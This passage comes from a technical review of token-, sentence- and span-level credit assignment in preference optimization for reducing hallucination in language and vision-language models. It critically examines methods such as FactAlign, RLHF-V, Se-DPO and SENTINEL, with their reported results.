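Relabelling gets more training signal from each answer and protects true statements that appear alongside false ones. It also rewards true sentences that come after an error, which could teach the model to recover from its mistakes. But when some labels are wrong, relabelling pushes more sentences the wrong way than masking does, as the earlier calculation showed.

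Like the mask, sentence labels don't account for what a sentence leads to. If a rejected answer mentions the composer's studies, masking only leaves that mention out of the loss, but fKTO would encourage the model to make it, even if invented teachers and dates tend to follow. FactAlign's whole-answer loss can offset this, since answers with many errors are more likely to count as bad.

A model could also lower its loss by learning to pad its answers with safe filler, because a true sentence counts as good even if it is irrelevant or repeats an earlier one. Li and colleagues' experiments with BALTO, their token-level reinforcement learning method, suggest that the size of the reward matters. BALTO normally balances the total reward for true tokens against the total penalty for false ones. They compared this with a fixed reward for each true token and with no reward at all.

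| Reward for true tokens, financial questions | Answers with no false claims | Answers that keep enough information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Balanced against the penalties | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| Fixed at 1 per token | 49.6% | 77.4% |

Some reward for true text improved both measures, but a fixed reward produced answers with more information and many more errors. False tokens were rare in these answers, so a fixed reward for every true token far outweighed the penalties for false ones.

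fKTO has a similar imbalance whenever most sentences are good. The training log in *FactAlign-LLaMA-3-8B*, the model card for a released version of FactAlign, lists about 30 good sentences for every 7 bad ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, or less when avoiding bad outputs is the priority. By that rule, each bad sentence should have about three to four times the weight of a good one. Huang and Chen don't report any such adjustment.

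### What the sentence loss added

Huang and Chen ran their main experiments on Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, which they first fine-tuned on general instructions. They tested it on LongFact, a set of questions about specific people, places, events and other objects in 38 topics, and added a request for as many details as possible to the questions. The same automatic checker produced the training labels and graded the test.

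| Model | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Before FactAlign | 61.74 | 77.41 |
| FactAlign, three rounds | 86.51 | 79.59 |
| FactAlign, one round | 77.10 | 78.44 |
| One round without fKTO | 73.12 | 73.27 |
| One round without factuality data | 68.86 | 69.93 |
| One round without general-domain data | 61.33 | 65.72 |

Removing fKTO lowered F1@100 by 4.0 points and precision by 5.2. With only the whole-answer loss, the model was less precise than before training, although its F1@100 had risen by 11 points. The sentence labels therefore seem to have worked as intended, letting the model write more without becoming less accurate.

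The size of the effect is uncertain. Moving the threshold for a good answer from 0.75 to 0.65 or 0.85 lowered F1@100 by about three points, nearly as much as removing fKTO did. Removing fKTO also removes part of the training signal. A useful control would keep the sentence loss but give every sentence the label of its answer. A drop in precision would show that the sentence verdicts matter, not just the additional loss term.

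### Twice as many claims

Each of the three rounds uses new prompts and fresh answers from the current model. The second and third rounds added 9.4 points of F1@100 but only 1.2 points of precision. Huang and Chen found that answers quickly became stale and that training on them for several passes gave worse results.

Over all three rounds, the number of claims per answer doubled, while precision rose by about two points. The counts of supported and unsupported claims below are estimates based on the average number of claims and average precision.

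| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B before | 66.8 | 77.41% | 52 | 15 |
| Gemma-2B after | 135.1 | 79.59% | 108 | 28 |
| Phi3-Mini before | 81.5 | 74.41% | 61 | 21 |
| Phi3-Mini after | 106.7 | 78.29% | 84 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B before | 121.5 | 71.89% | 87 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B after | 132.6 | 78.46% | 104 | 29 |

Gemma's answers contained nearly twice as many unsupported claims as before. The test prompts ask for detail, so the user wants longer answers, but the 25-point rise in F1@100 comes mostly from recall. Llama-3's results are better evidence of improved accuracy, because its supported claims increased while its unsupported ones declined.

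The whole-answer label helps explain the growth, because it counts short answers as bad however accurate they are. To reach an F1@100 of 0.75, an answer needs about 73 supported claims at Gemma's initial precision, and 60 even if it has no errors. Huang and Chen could shift the balance between precision and recall by labelling some answers by precision and others by recall. Using only precision gave the most precise model, and using only recall gave the one with the highest recall.

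An answer can score higher and still contain an obvious invention. When asked about the Hague Conventions, the trained Gemma listed a 1998 convention on the rights of "Visigothic Migrants", although the Visigoths were a people of late antiquity. Its answer scored 78.9, while the untrained model's answer, with about as many claims, scored 63.4.

The scores also show which recall formula the experiments used. For Gemma before training, the printed formula, which counts all claims, would give a recall of 0.67 and an F1@100 of about 72. The standard definition, which counts only supported claims, gives a recall of 0.52 and an F1@100 of about 62, close to the reported 61.74. The printed formula is therefore probably a mistake.

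### Instability and the need for general data

Huang and Chen report that fKTO occasionally made training unstable. They suspect the sentence labels were too sparse, because the factuality data made up only a small part of the training mixture. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset whose pairs they split into single good and bad answers.

Without the general data, the model overfitted and often repeated itself, and precision fell almost 12 points below its level before training. Repetition is to be expected from a method that rewards every true sentence, even one that repeats an earlier point. Training on the general data alone raised F1@100 by seven points, so these data also account for part of the gain in that score. Huang and Chen suggest that general human preferences may include a preference for factuality, but longer answers are a more likely explanation, because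 precision fell by more than seven points in that run.

The factuality data helped less on topics left out of training. Huang and Chen trained on half the topics and compared the results with training on general data alone. F1@100 was 7.0 points higher on the topics used in training and 4.0 points higher on the other half. In a later reproduction, Amatya and colleagues measured a gain of 2.7 points for the released Llama-3 model but a loss of 2.6 for a Gemma model they retrained without general data.

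In the released model's training log, the average log-probability of good sentences fell from −6.04 under the reference model to −6.73, while that of bad sentences fell from −7.58 to −8.63. A typical good sentence thus became about half as probable and a typical bad one about a third as probable. The gap widened as intended, but fKTO is supposed to raise the probability of good sentences. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that too high a learning rate can cause both probabilities to fall.

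The log also records the sentence-level drift from the reference model as "nan" (not a number), so the reference point for sentences may not have worked as intended. The training dataset's name contains "0.8" and "fg0.5". If these are the thresholds for answers and sentences, this model was trained with a more lenient sentence rule than the paper's, and a sentence with half its claims unsupported could have counted as good.

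KTO can also weight parts of an answer differently without judging whether each part is true. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) labels a model's written reasoning as good if it leads to a correct final answer that the model misses without reasoning, and as bad in the opposite case. Other language models tag each segment of the reasoning by type, such as retrieval or self-verification. A segment gets more weight if the transition from the previous segment's type to its own is more common in reasoning with the same label than in the data as a whole. On Qwen3-8B, this method scored 83.3 on LongFact, above the 80.7 from plain KTO but below the 85.0 from supervised fine-tuning.

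## Weighting tokens and spans instead of masking them

A mask multiplies each sentence's log-ratio by 0 or 1. The general form allows any weight $c_t \ge 0$ on each token. With $\rho_t$ as the token's log-ratio, the margin becomes

$$m = \beta\Bigl(\sum_{t \in y_w} c_t\,\rho_t \;-\; \sum_{t \in y_l} c_t\,\rho_t\Bigr),$$

and the loss is still $-\log\sigma(m)$. Ordinary DPO sets every weight to 1. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* likewise treats earlier methods as special cases of one weighting scheme. If the weights are constants, the push on a token has the strength $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,c_t$, so a weight of 2 doubles a token's push compared with a neighbour whose weight is 1.

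Graded weights can express how serious an error is or how sure the annotator is. For example, if an annotator gives a sentence in the chosen answer a 70% chance of being true, the loss could give it a weight of 0.7. But a non-negative weight can't reverse the direction of the update, so training still pushes up the probability of a false sentence in a chosen answer unless its weight is zero.

### Human corrections of image descriptions

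Researchers developed weights from outside labels mainly for models that describe images. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct the wrong parts of a model's answers, then used each corrected answer as the chosen one and the original as the rejected one. They collected corrections for about 1,400 prompts, with an average of 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments per answer. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

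Their loss replaces the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average over its unchanged tokens $U$ and its corrected tokens $C$:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{t \in U} \log \pi(t \mid \text{prefix}) + \gamma \sum_{t \in C} \log \pi(t \mid \text{prefix})\Bigr], \qquad N = |U| + \gamma\,|C|.$$

With $\gamma = 5$, a corrected token counts five times as much as an unchanged one. If corrected segments average three words, they make up about 12% of the answer but 41% of its weight. Dividing by $N$ keeps longer answers from scoring higher.

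Human annotators then marked hallucinations in the answers to 146 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers with each type of error.

| Model | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, the original model | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| After fine-tuning on VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| With corrections and ordinary DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
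| With corrections and weights (RLHF-V) | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

The abstract of *RLHF-V* reports a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, but this figure covers only objects. Across all types of hallucination, the reduction is 26%, from 74.7% to 55.5% of answers. Half of that reduction comes from fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of human-answered questions about images. The weights account for the last two percentage points, or three answers out of 146. They made no difference to errors about objects, and errors about numbers were more common with them.

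Weighting should have only a small effect on this kind of data. The two answers are identical up to the first correction, so the log-ratios of that text cancel in ordinary DPO. Later unchanged text follows slightly different prefixes, but much of it probably cancels too. The corrected words therefore dominate the margin even without weighting.

The corrections themselves seem to matter more. Training on 200 of them left the model hallucinating about as often as training on roughly 2,200 whole-answer rankings from another project. The two datasets differ in more than the type of label, however, because the corrected answers came from Muffin itself.

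### Severity scores

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, replaced the human annotators with models, which also made the labels much cheaper. Their method, HSA-DPO, builds its pairs in three steps:

1. GPT-4 and GPT-4V label a small set of answers sentence by sentence, giving the type of each hallucination, a reason and a severity score. A minor detail scores 1, a noticeable error 2, and a fabrication that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene 3.
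2. A smaller open-weight model learns to produce these labels and applies them to new answers.
3. A second open-weight model, LLaVA-1.5, rewrites each answer to remove the errors found. The rewritten answer is the chosen one and the original is the rejected one.

The severity scores enter the loss as an average over the rejected answer's $T$ sentences, with error-free sentences scoring 0:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \text{severity}_j, \qquad m = \beta\,\bigl(\rho(y_w) - S\,\rho(y_l)\bigr).$$

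The labels apply to sentences, but $S$ multiplies the log-ratio of the whole rejected answer. True and false sentences in it get the same weight, so this part of the method assigns no credit within an answer. The multiplier also often weakens the penalty, because tokens get a larger weight than in ordinary DPO only if the answer's average severity is above 1. For example, a five-sentence answer with one complete fabrication has an $S$ of 0.6.

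F-DPO, by Chaduvula and colleagues, uses a similarly coarse signal for text. To require a larger margin, it subtracts a constant $\lambda$ from $m$, which raises the factor shared by all tokens from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(\lambda - m)$.

The ablation for HSA-DPO shows how much each part contributes. The figures are the percentages of answers with a hallucination on two benchmarks.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Object HalBench | AMBER |
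|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 36.4 |
| Rewriting without detection | 42.1 | 32.4 |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0 | 27.3 |
| Detection and rewriting, ordinary DPO | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| Detection and rewriting, severity scores | 5.3 | 13.4 |

Removing the severity scores raises the rates by 1.4 and 2.1 points, while removing the detector eliminates most of the improvement. As in RLHF-V, the sentence-level labels help mainly by producing better pairs. Xiao and colleagues did not test a constant multiplier in place of $S$, so the small gain from the scores may come partly from changing the penalty's overall strength.

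The abstract reports reductions of 76.3% on Object HalBench and 36.1% on AMBER, but the reductions calculated from the table are 89% and 63%. The trained model also covers slightly less of each image, with AMBER's coverage score falling from 51.0 to 47.3.

Work on images continues to add finer-grained terms to the training objective. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) combines a preference for visual evidence with a term for the answer span and a term that limits drift at each token.

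### From images to text

The weighted loss isn't specific to images, and Yu and colleagues suggest that their approach could also reduce hallucination in text models. Text versions of the idea include Jiang and colleagues' DPO-BMC, which puts extra weight on the words that differ between an answer and its edited version, and *2D-DPO*, which weights each segment by scores for several qualities. A simpler version of 2D-DPO with one score per segment still outperformed every other method in that paper's comparison, but the evaluation measured general quality.

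Corrections are riskier in text written from memory than in image descriptions. When a model describes an image, the evidence is in its prompt, so a corrected color or number teaches it to read the image better. But if an annotator corrects a birth year in a biography written from memory, a weight of 5 trains the model hardest on a fact it may never have learned, which could make hallucination worse, as in the pilot study for FLAME. Deleting the false claim, or replacing it with one the model already gets right in other samples, would avoid this.

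Severity should transfer more easily. A wrong profession misleads the reader of a biography more than a wrong middle name, and a token weight could reflect this if applied only to the words containing the error.

### Se-DPO and the size of the implicit reward

Most recent weighting methods for text avoid outside labels and compute the weights from quantities that training already produces. In Se-DPO, Zhao and colleagues treat each token's implicit reward as its true reward $r_t$ plus random noise with variance $v_t$. If the noise is independent across tokens, the weighted sum has a noise variance of $\sum_t c_t^2 v_t$. They look for the weights that minimize this variance while keeping the total signal, $\sum_t c_t |r_t|$, at a fixed value $K$. Setting the derivative of

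$$\sum_t c_t^2 v_t - \lambda\Bigl(\sum_t c_t |r_t| - K\Bigr)$$

with respect to $c_t$ to zero gives $2 c_t v_t = \lambda |r_t|$, and therefore

$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{v_t}.$$

A token with twice the reward gets twice the weight, and a token with twice the noise variance gets half.

The absolute value is a problem for factuality because it gives a false token in the chosen answer, which should have a negative reward, the same weight as a true token with an equally large positive reward. The loss then raises the false token's probability more strongly than before. If the constraint instead used each token's contribution to the margin, which is $r_t$ in the chosen answer and $-r_t$ in the rejected one, tokens with a negative contribution would get a weight of zero. With equal noise and rewards of 1 for true text and −1 for false text, the best weights would be exactly those of Mask-DPO.

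Since the true rewards are unknown, Se-DPO uses the model's current implicit rewards. It uses the reference model's entropy for the noise. Entropy measures how uncertain the reference model is about the next token, and it had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the variance of the implicit rewards across later checkpoints. A very small neural network turns the two quantities into a weight, because a simple ratio becomes unstable where entropy is near zero. Se-DPO trains this network alongside the language model and keeps the average weight in each answer at 1. Training takes about 7% longer than with ordinary DPO.

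Answers A and B from the earlier example illustrate the risk. Suppose all sentences are equally long and equally noisy, and weights are proportional to the size of the log-ratio.

| Sentence | Verdict | Log-ratio | Weight | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | correct | 1 | 0.71 | up |
| A2 | correct | 2 | 1.43 | up |
| A3 | correct | 1 | 0.71 | up |
| A4 | correct | 0 | 0 | up |
| A5 | wrong | 3 | 2.14 | up |
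| B1, B2 | correct | 1 | 1.25 each | down |
| B3, B5 | wrong | −1 | 1.25 each | down |
| B4 | wrong | 0 | 0 | down |

The false sentence A5 gets the largest weight because the model has already learned it most strongly. Sentences A5, B1 and B2, which DPO pushes the wrong way, carry 46% of the total weight, up from 30% under ordinary DPO. The learned network may behave differently, but it also receives only the size of the reward, not its sign.

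Zhao and colleagues' algebra implies that a larger weight means a stricter penalty for straying from the reference model. They describe it as a looser penalty, an interpretation mentioned earlier in connection with masks. If the penalty at a token has strength $\beta_t$, the token's reward in the ideal model is $\beta_t \rho_t$ plus a term that depends only on the prefix, so the token's weight in the margin is $\beta_t/\beta$. A weight of zero then means no penalty, which fits the way masked sentences can drift freely. The formula for the weights and the experiments don't depend on the looser-penalty interpretation.

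### Changing weights and mixed benchmark results

Se-DPO updates its weights throughout training because the important tokens change. In a separate small run, only 33.6% of the tokens with weights in the top 20% early in training were still in the top 20% at the end. Two random selections would overlap by about 20%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fixed weights become outdated.

They support this with a version that computes the weights once, after about the first 4% of training, and then freezes them. This version barely improved on DPO, but the weights are least reliable that early in training, so fixed weights from a completed DPO run would be a fairer comparison.

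The main experiments use general preference data. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers over a GPT-4 model's, and MT-Bench scores answers out of ten. Each cell gives the DPO result first, then the Se-DPO result.

| Model, and reward model that ranked the answers | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PairRM | 41.7% → 47.2% | 30.4% → 42.6% | 8.0 → 7.4 |
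| Llama-3-8B, ArmoRM | 40.8% → 50.6% | 36.2% → 43.3% | 8.2 → 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ArmoRM | 29.6% → 34.2% | 23.2% → 28.8% | 7.9 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ArmoRM | 40.8% → 44.4% | 26.4% → 29.6% | 8.0 → 7.9 |

Both Llama-3-8B models scored below the untrained model's 7.9 on MT-Bench. In the PairRM run, Se-DPO scored above 9 in writing, roleplay, science and the humanities, but only 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in mathematics. The low scores are all in categories where answers are usually either right or wrong. Without the same breakdown for DPO, it is unclear whether the weights caused these low scores, but the pattern is a reason to be cautious about using the weights for factuality.

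Longer answers explain only part of the gains. In the ArmoRM run, Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval answers became about 21% longer, but its length-corrected win rate still rose from 38.2% to 47.4%.

### Tokens that rise in rejected answers

*TLRS-DPO* keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds a penalty for certain tokens in the rejected answer. It converts each token's log-ratio into a risk score, for example by setting negative values to zero, and selects tokens whose risk is at or above a threshold. The threshold is the median risk plus a multiple of the typical deviation from the median. The penalty is the average risk of the selected tokens, and its strength grows during training.

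But a high log-ratio in a rejected answer doesn't necessarily mean the text is bad. In answer B, only B1 and B2 have positive log-ratios, and both are true. B3 and B5 have already lost probability and B4 has not changed, so the extra penalty would fall entirely on B1 and B2. This could easily happen in factuality training, because other pairs may correctly raise the probability of a true statement that also appears in a rejected answer.

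The method improved results on general benchmarks. It raised the win rate from 62.8% to 73.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 51.2% to 64.1% on Arena-Hard, and raised accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 58.3% to 67.5%. When 20% of the training pairs had their labels swapped, the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 2.9%, compared with 8.7% for DPO. The only evidence about hallucination is a picture of one example in which an invented phrase received high risk scores.

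### Two contrasting models

*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) estimates each token's reward from two additional models, one that favours good answers and one that favours bad ones. In the most successful version, the first is trained with ordinary DPO and the second with DPO on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. A token's weight is $e^{d_t}$ in the chosen answer and $e^{-d_t}$ in the rejected one, where $d_t$ is the token's log-probability under the first model minus that under the second, limited to between −0.5 and 1.5.

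Unlike Se-DPO, this method uses the sign of the estimated reward, so it works like a soft mask. In a chosen answer, token weights range from 0.61 for tokens that look bad to 4.48 for those that look good. In a rejected answer, they range from 0.22 for tokens that look good to 1.65 for those that look bad. If the estimates tracked factual accuracy, the loss would give more weight to the text Mask-DPO keeps than to the text it drops.

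The published tests cover safety, helpfulness and summaries. After training on safety preferences with estimated token weights, 96.7% of Llama-2-7B's answers to harmful requests were safe according to an automatic classifier, compared with 74.9% with equal weights and 21% with random weights. The random result may be so low partly because those weights reportedly ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, so about a quarter of them would have been negative and reversed the training signal for their tokens. Shuffling the estimated weights among tokens would have been a better control.

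### Which methods were tested for factuality

Token weights derived from a model's own signals are meant to identify the tokens that decide a preference, and those tokens need not be false. For example, accurate answers may often include "is believed to" because cautious answers contain fewer errors, so a method that looks for differences between chosen and rejected answers could give that phrase a high weight. It might also give a high weight to a wrong date in an otherwise strong answer for the same reason.

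In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) illustrate the need for token weights with the false statement that Australia's capital is Sydney because it is the largest city. They note that the words about the largest city are not directly responsible for the mistake. But PORT derives its weights from how each token's log-probability ranks within its batch, which measures how expected the token is. A wrong token like "Sydney" may be quite expected there, while the correct birth year of an obscure composer is not.

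| Method | Source of the weights | Tests | Factuality result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Se-DPO | size of implicit reward, entropy | general quality | none |
| TLRS-DPO | high log-ratios in rejected answers | general quality, safety, mathematics | one illustrated example |
| TIS-DPO | two contrasting models | safety, helpfulness, summaries | none |
| PORT | ranks of token probabilities | dialogue and instructions with noisy labels | none |
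| SparsePO | learned masks | sentiment, dialogue, summaries, code | lower score combining faithfulness and diversity |
| TI-DPO | gradients and position | general quality, code, truthfulness | 62.0 on TruthfulQA |

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) takes its weights from the model's attention while the model compares the two answers. It also reports results only on general benchmarks.

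*SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) trains small networks that take the reference model's internal representations as input and give each token a weight, often exactly zero. The weights multiply both the token's log-ratio and a penalty for drift. On film reviews, where the aim was positive sentiment, the learned weights were larger on phrases that express an opinion, such as "watch it again". On summaries of Reddit posts, the method produced more relevant text for a given level of variety, but did worse on EDNA, which combines variety with faithfulness to the source. The gap disappeared at the highest sampling temperature. The combined score doesn't show how much of the loss was in faithfulness.

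Christopoulou and colleagues also had little success with code, where ordinary DPO did best on one of two benchmarks. They suggest it is hard to tell which tokens make a program run correctly. False claims are often easier to locate, but only for an annotator with access to the facts.

TI-DPO has the only direct truthfulness score. In *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) weight each token by how strongly it affects the model's most confident prediction at the end of the answer, and give extra weight to tokens near the middle. They report 62.0 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and describe this as well above strong baselines. But neither part of the weight depends on whether a token is true. The method also adds a second loss that pulls the model's new outputs towards the chosen answer, so the score alone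 can't show that the weights made the model more truthful. TruthfulQA is a poor substitute for counting errors in long answers.

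## Preference pairs that differ in one sentence or claim

Preference pairs can assign credit to a single sentence or claim without any change to the loss. Suppose two answers differ only in a cellist's birth year, which the chosen answer gives as 1955 and the rejected answer gives as 1951. The label on the whole answer then also applies to the claim about the birth year. Researchers build such pairs by asking about a single fact, by editing an answer, or by sampling several next sentences after the same text.

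### Single-fact questions in APEFT

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, first trained two models on about 2,750 response-level pairs each. Each pair consisted of biographies the models had written, ranked by FActScore. DPO and most of the four other losses they tried made new biographies more accurate, but results on other kinds of question improved little or got worse.

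Their remedy, APEFT, adds pairs about single facts:

1. ChatGPT splits the training biographies into claims.
2. The model judges several times, at a temperature of 1, whether each claim is true or false. The claim is "known" if every verdict is correct, "unknown" if none is, and "potentially known" otherwise.
3. Each potentially known claim becomes a pair. The prompt is the true-or-false question, the chosen answer is one of the model's correct verdicts, and the rejected answer is one of its wrong verdicts.

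APEFT might, for example, sample the model's verdict ten times on the false claim that Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951. If the model calls the claim false seven times, APEFT treats it as potentially known and pairs a "false" verdict with a "true" one. If the model calls it true all ten times, APEFT drops the claim, which avoids training on a fact the model may never have learned. Each pair isolates one fact, but it trains the model to judge sentences rather than write them.

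Yuan and colleagues made 2,063 such pairs for each model and mixed them with the biography pairs. As a control, they replaced the 2,063 pairs with pairs from randomly selected trivia questions about famous people, which the model also answered correctly only some of the time. The table shows the results with DPO, in percent. The first two columns give factual precision and the next two give accuracy.

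| Training | Biographies | Open-ended requests | False-premise questions | Short questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, untuned | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 | 58.4 |
| Biography pairs | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| With trivia pairs | 87.5 | 64.7 | 29.2 | 71.6 | 63.2 |
| With single-fact pairs | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 | 65.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, untuned | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
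| Biography pairs | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| With trivia pairs | 91.8 | 71.7 | 50.2 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
| With single-fact pairs | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 | 76.2 |

Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 3.45% from the single-fact pairs, but the gains in their ten comparisons (two models, five losses) average 4.1 points, with 1.4 for LLaMA-2 and 6.8 for LLaMA-3. These gains are relative to training on biography pairs alone, which had lowered LLaMA-3's average under every loss. With DPO, LLaMA-3 was still two points worse after APEFT than before any of this training, although three of the other losses brought it above its starting point.

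Much of the gain comes from questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). On LLaMA-3, the single-fact pairs raised accuracy on these questions by 10 to 32 points, while precision on open-ended requests fell with all five loss functions. Spotting a false premise is close to the true-or-false task that the single-fact pairs teach. Without the false-premise questions, the trivia pairs give a higher average than the single-fact pairs in nine of the ten comparisons.

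The results for LLaMA-2 support the method better. Its precision rose under every loss, by 0.4 to 3.6 points, on both biographies and open-ended requests. Training a model to judge single claims can therefore improve precision in its long answers, but it didn't do so reliably.

The diagnosis behind APEFT is also doubtful. Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning that response-level training hardly changes the model on unfamiliar questions. They found that the trained LLaMA-2 chose tokens the untrained model would not have ranked first almost three times as often in biographies as in open-ended answers. But DPO training on biographies also cut LLaMA-3's accuracy on false-premise questions by 27 points, a large change in behaviour.

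### Rewriting one disliked span at a time

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) creates preference pairs by editing a model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questions about a document in its prompt. Annotators marked the spans they disliked and gave reasons, which took little longer than ranking two answers. The same model then rewrote each answer from left to right, fixing one disliked span at a time. Each pair consists of two consecutive versions, with the later one preferred. The 277 annotated answers yielded 1,303 pairs.

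One answer analysed a restaurant review. In the final version, a redundant second sentence is gone, the reviewer values the "quality" of the nachos instead of their "quality and variety", and the explanation of why toppings matter is longer. If each change was a separate step, the first pair would differ only in the redundant sentence and the second only in the words "and variety".

CH-Wang and colleagues compared several ways of pairing the versions. Human annotators made 263 comparisons between the resulting models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The researchers converted these results into Elo ratings.

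| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on the final versions | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two separate answers, ranked | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, number matched | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

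These scores measure general preference, not factuality. Only three of the 19 listed reasons for disliking a span concern accuracy: a false statement, a wrong source, and a misrepresented source. The others include wordiness, tone, and lack of depth.

Models trained on stepwise edits scored 169 points higher than models trained on ordinary ranked pairs, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points. The models also had different starting points, because CH-Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the ones trained on edits on the final versions. This fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the lead, since it left the score almost unchanged by itself.

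The results don't show that smaller edits are better than larger ones. The 22-point gap between all stepwise edits and full rewrites is not statistically significant. With the number of pairs matched, stepwise edits were 8 points ahead of full rewrites according to the human judges but 15 points behind according to the automatic one. Pairs with only the first edit did much worse than the matched stepwise pairs, even though both kinds of pair differ by one edit, so variety in the edits may matter more than their size.

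For DPO, there is a mathematical reason to expect stepwise edits and full rewrites to behave similarly. Let $g(a)$ be the gradient of the log-probability of version $a$. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so the updates from a chain of versions $a_0, \dots, a_n$ add up to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bigl(g(a_{i+1}) - g(a_i)\bigr) = \frac{\beta}{2}\bigl(g(a_n) - g(a_0)\bigr).$$

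The intermediate versions cancel because each is the chosen answer in one pair and the rejected answer in the next. The total update exactly equals the update from a single pair containing the original and the full rewrite. The two approaches differ only as the weights change or when the pairs fall into different training batches. But CH-Wang and colleagues used a different loss for their edited pairs, and the cancellation doesn't hold for it.

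### Alternative next sentences in SENTINEL

SENTINEL, a method by Peng and colleagues, generates image descriptions one sentence at a time and samples several candidates for each sentence. A parser extracts the objects that each candidate mentions, and two object detectors look for them in the image. A candidate counts as hallucinated if it mentions an object that neither detector finds, and as true if both detectors find every object it mentions.

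Suppose the description so far is "A blue bus is parked in a lot." One candidate is "A man is walking towards the bus," and another is "A bench stands beside the bus." If both detectors find the man and neither finds a bench, the two candidates form a pair with the first sentence as their shared prefix. SENTINEL then adds the sentence about the man to the description and repeats the process. About 4,000 images gave 8,600 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

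When Peng and colleagues left out objects on which the detectors disagreed, the hallucination rate was 4.3%. It was 8.3% when they treated those objects as hallucinated and 10.3% when they treated them as real. This favours leaving uncertain evidence out of training, at least for images.

Peng and colleagues also trained a model with ordinary DPO on 8,600 pairs of complete descriptions. They built the chosen descriptions from sentences without hallucinations and the rejected ones from sentences with them, so each description's label was right for nearly every sentence in it. The model's hallucination rate was still 10.1%, more than twice SENTINEL's. The shared prefix therefore seems to do more than make the labels correct. Peng and colleagues suggest that large differences between complete descriptions make training less stable.

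In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on SENTINEL's published pairs. The hallucination rate fell from 52.7% to 5.9% with the shared prefix in the prompt, but only to 27.4% without it. A smaller reduction was likely because removing the prefix presents a sentence from the middle of a description as a complete answer.

Ko and colleagues then measured how much the prefix widens the gap in implicit reward between the true and the false sentence. After DPO training, the prefix hardly widened the gap at all, which they call "context blindness". Adding a term that rewards this widening, along with a second DPO term without the prefix, lowered the hallucination rate from 5.9% to 4.8%. But a preference that ignores the earlier text isn't necessarily a fault, because the image determines whether a bench is present.

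For text, the closest methods come from mathematics and long-form writing. Step-DPO compares a correct and an incorrect next step after the same partial solution. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents it as a remedy for DPO's inability to locate a wrong step. *LongDPO* (2025) uses a tree search to build stepwise pairs for long texts. It keeps a shared memory of facts for consistency and uses critiques to improve weak chosen candidates. It aims to improve long-form writing in general. A factuality version could sample several next sentences of a biography and check their claims, as SENTINEL checks objects.

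### Why a shared prefix keeps the derivation intact

The original DPO derivation applies unchanged if the shared text counts as part of the prompt and the next sentence as the complete answer. Both sentences then have the same prompt, so the term that depends only on the prompt cancels from the difference in their rewards. Peng and colleagues point out that adding the shared text to the loss would change nothing, because its contribution cancels too. In a masked loss, the remaining sentences follow different prefixes, so some terms do not cancel.

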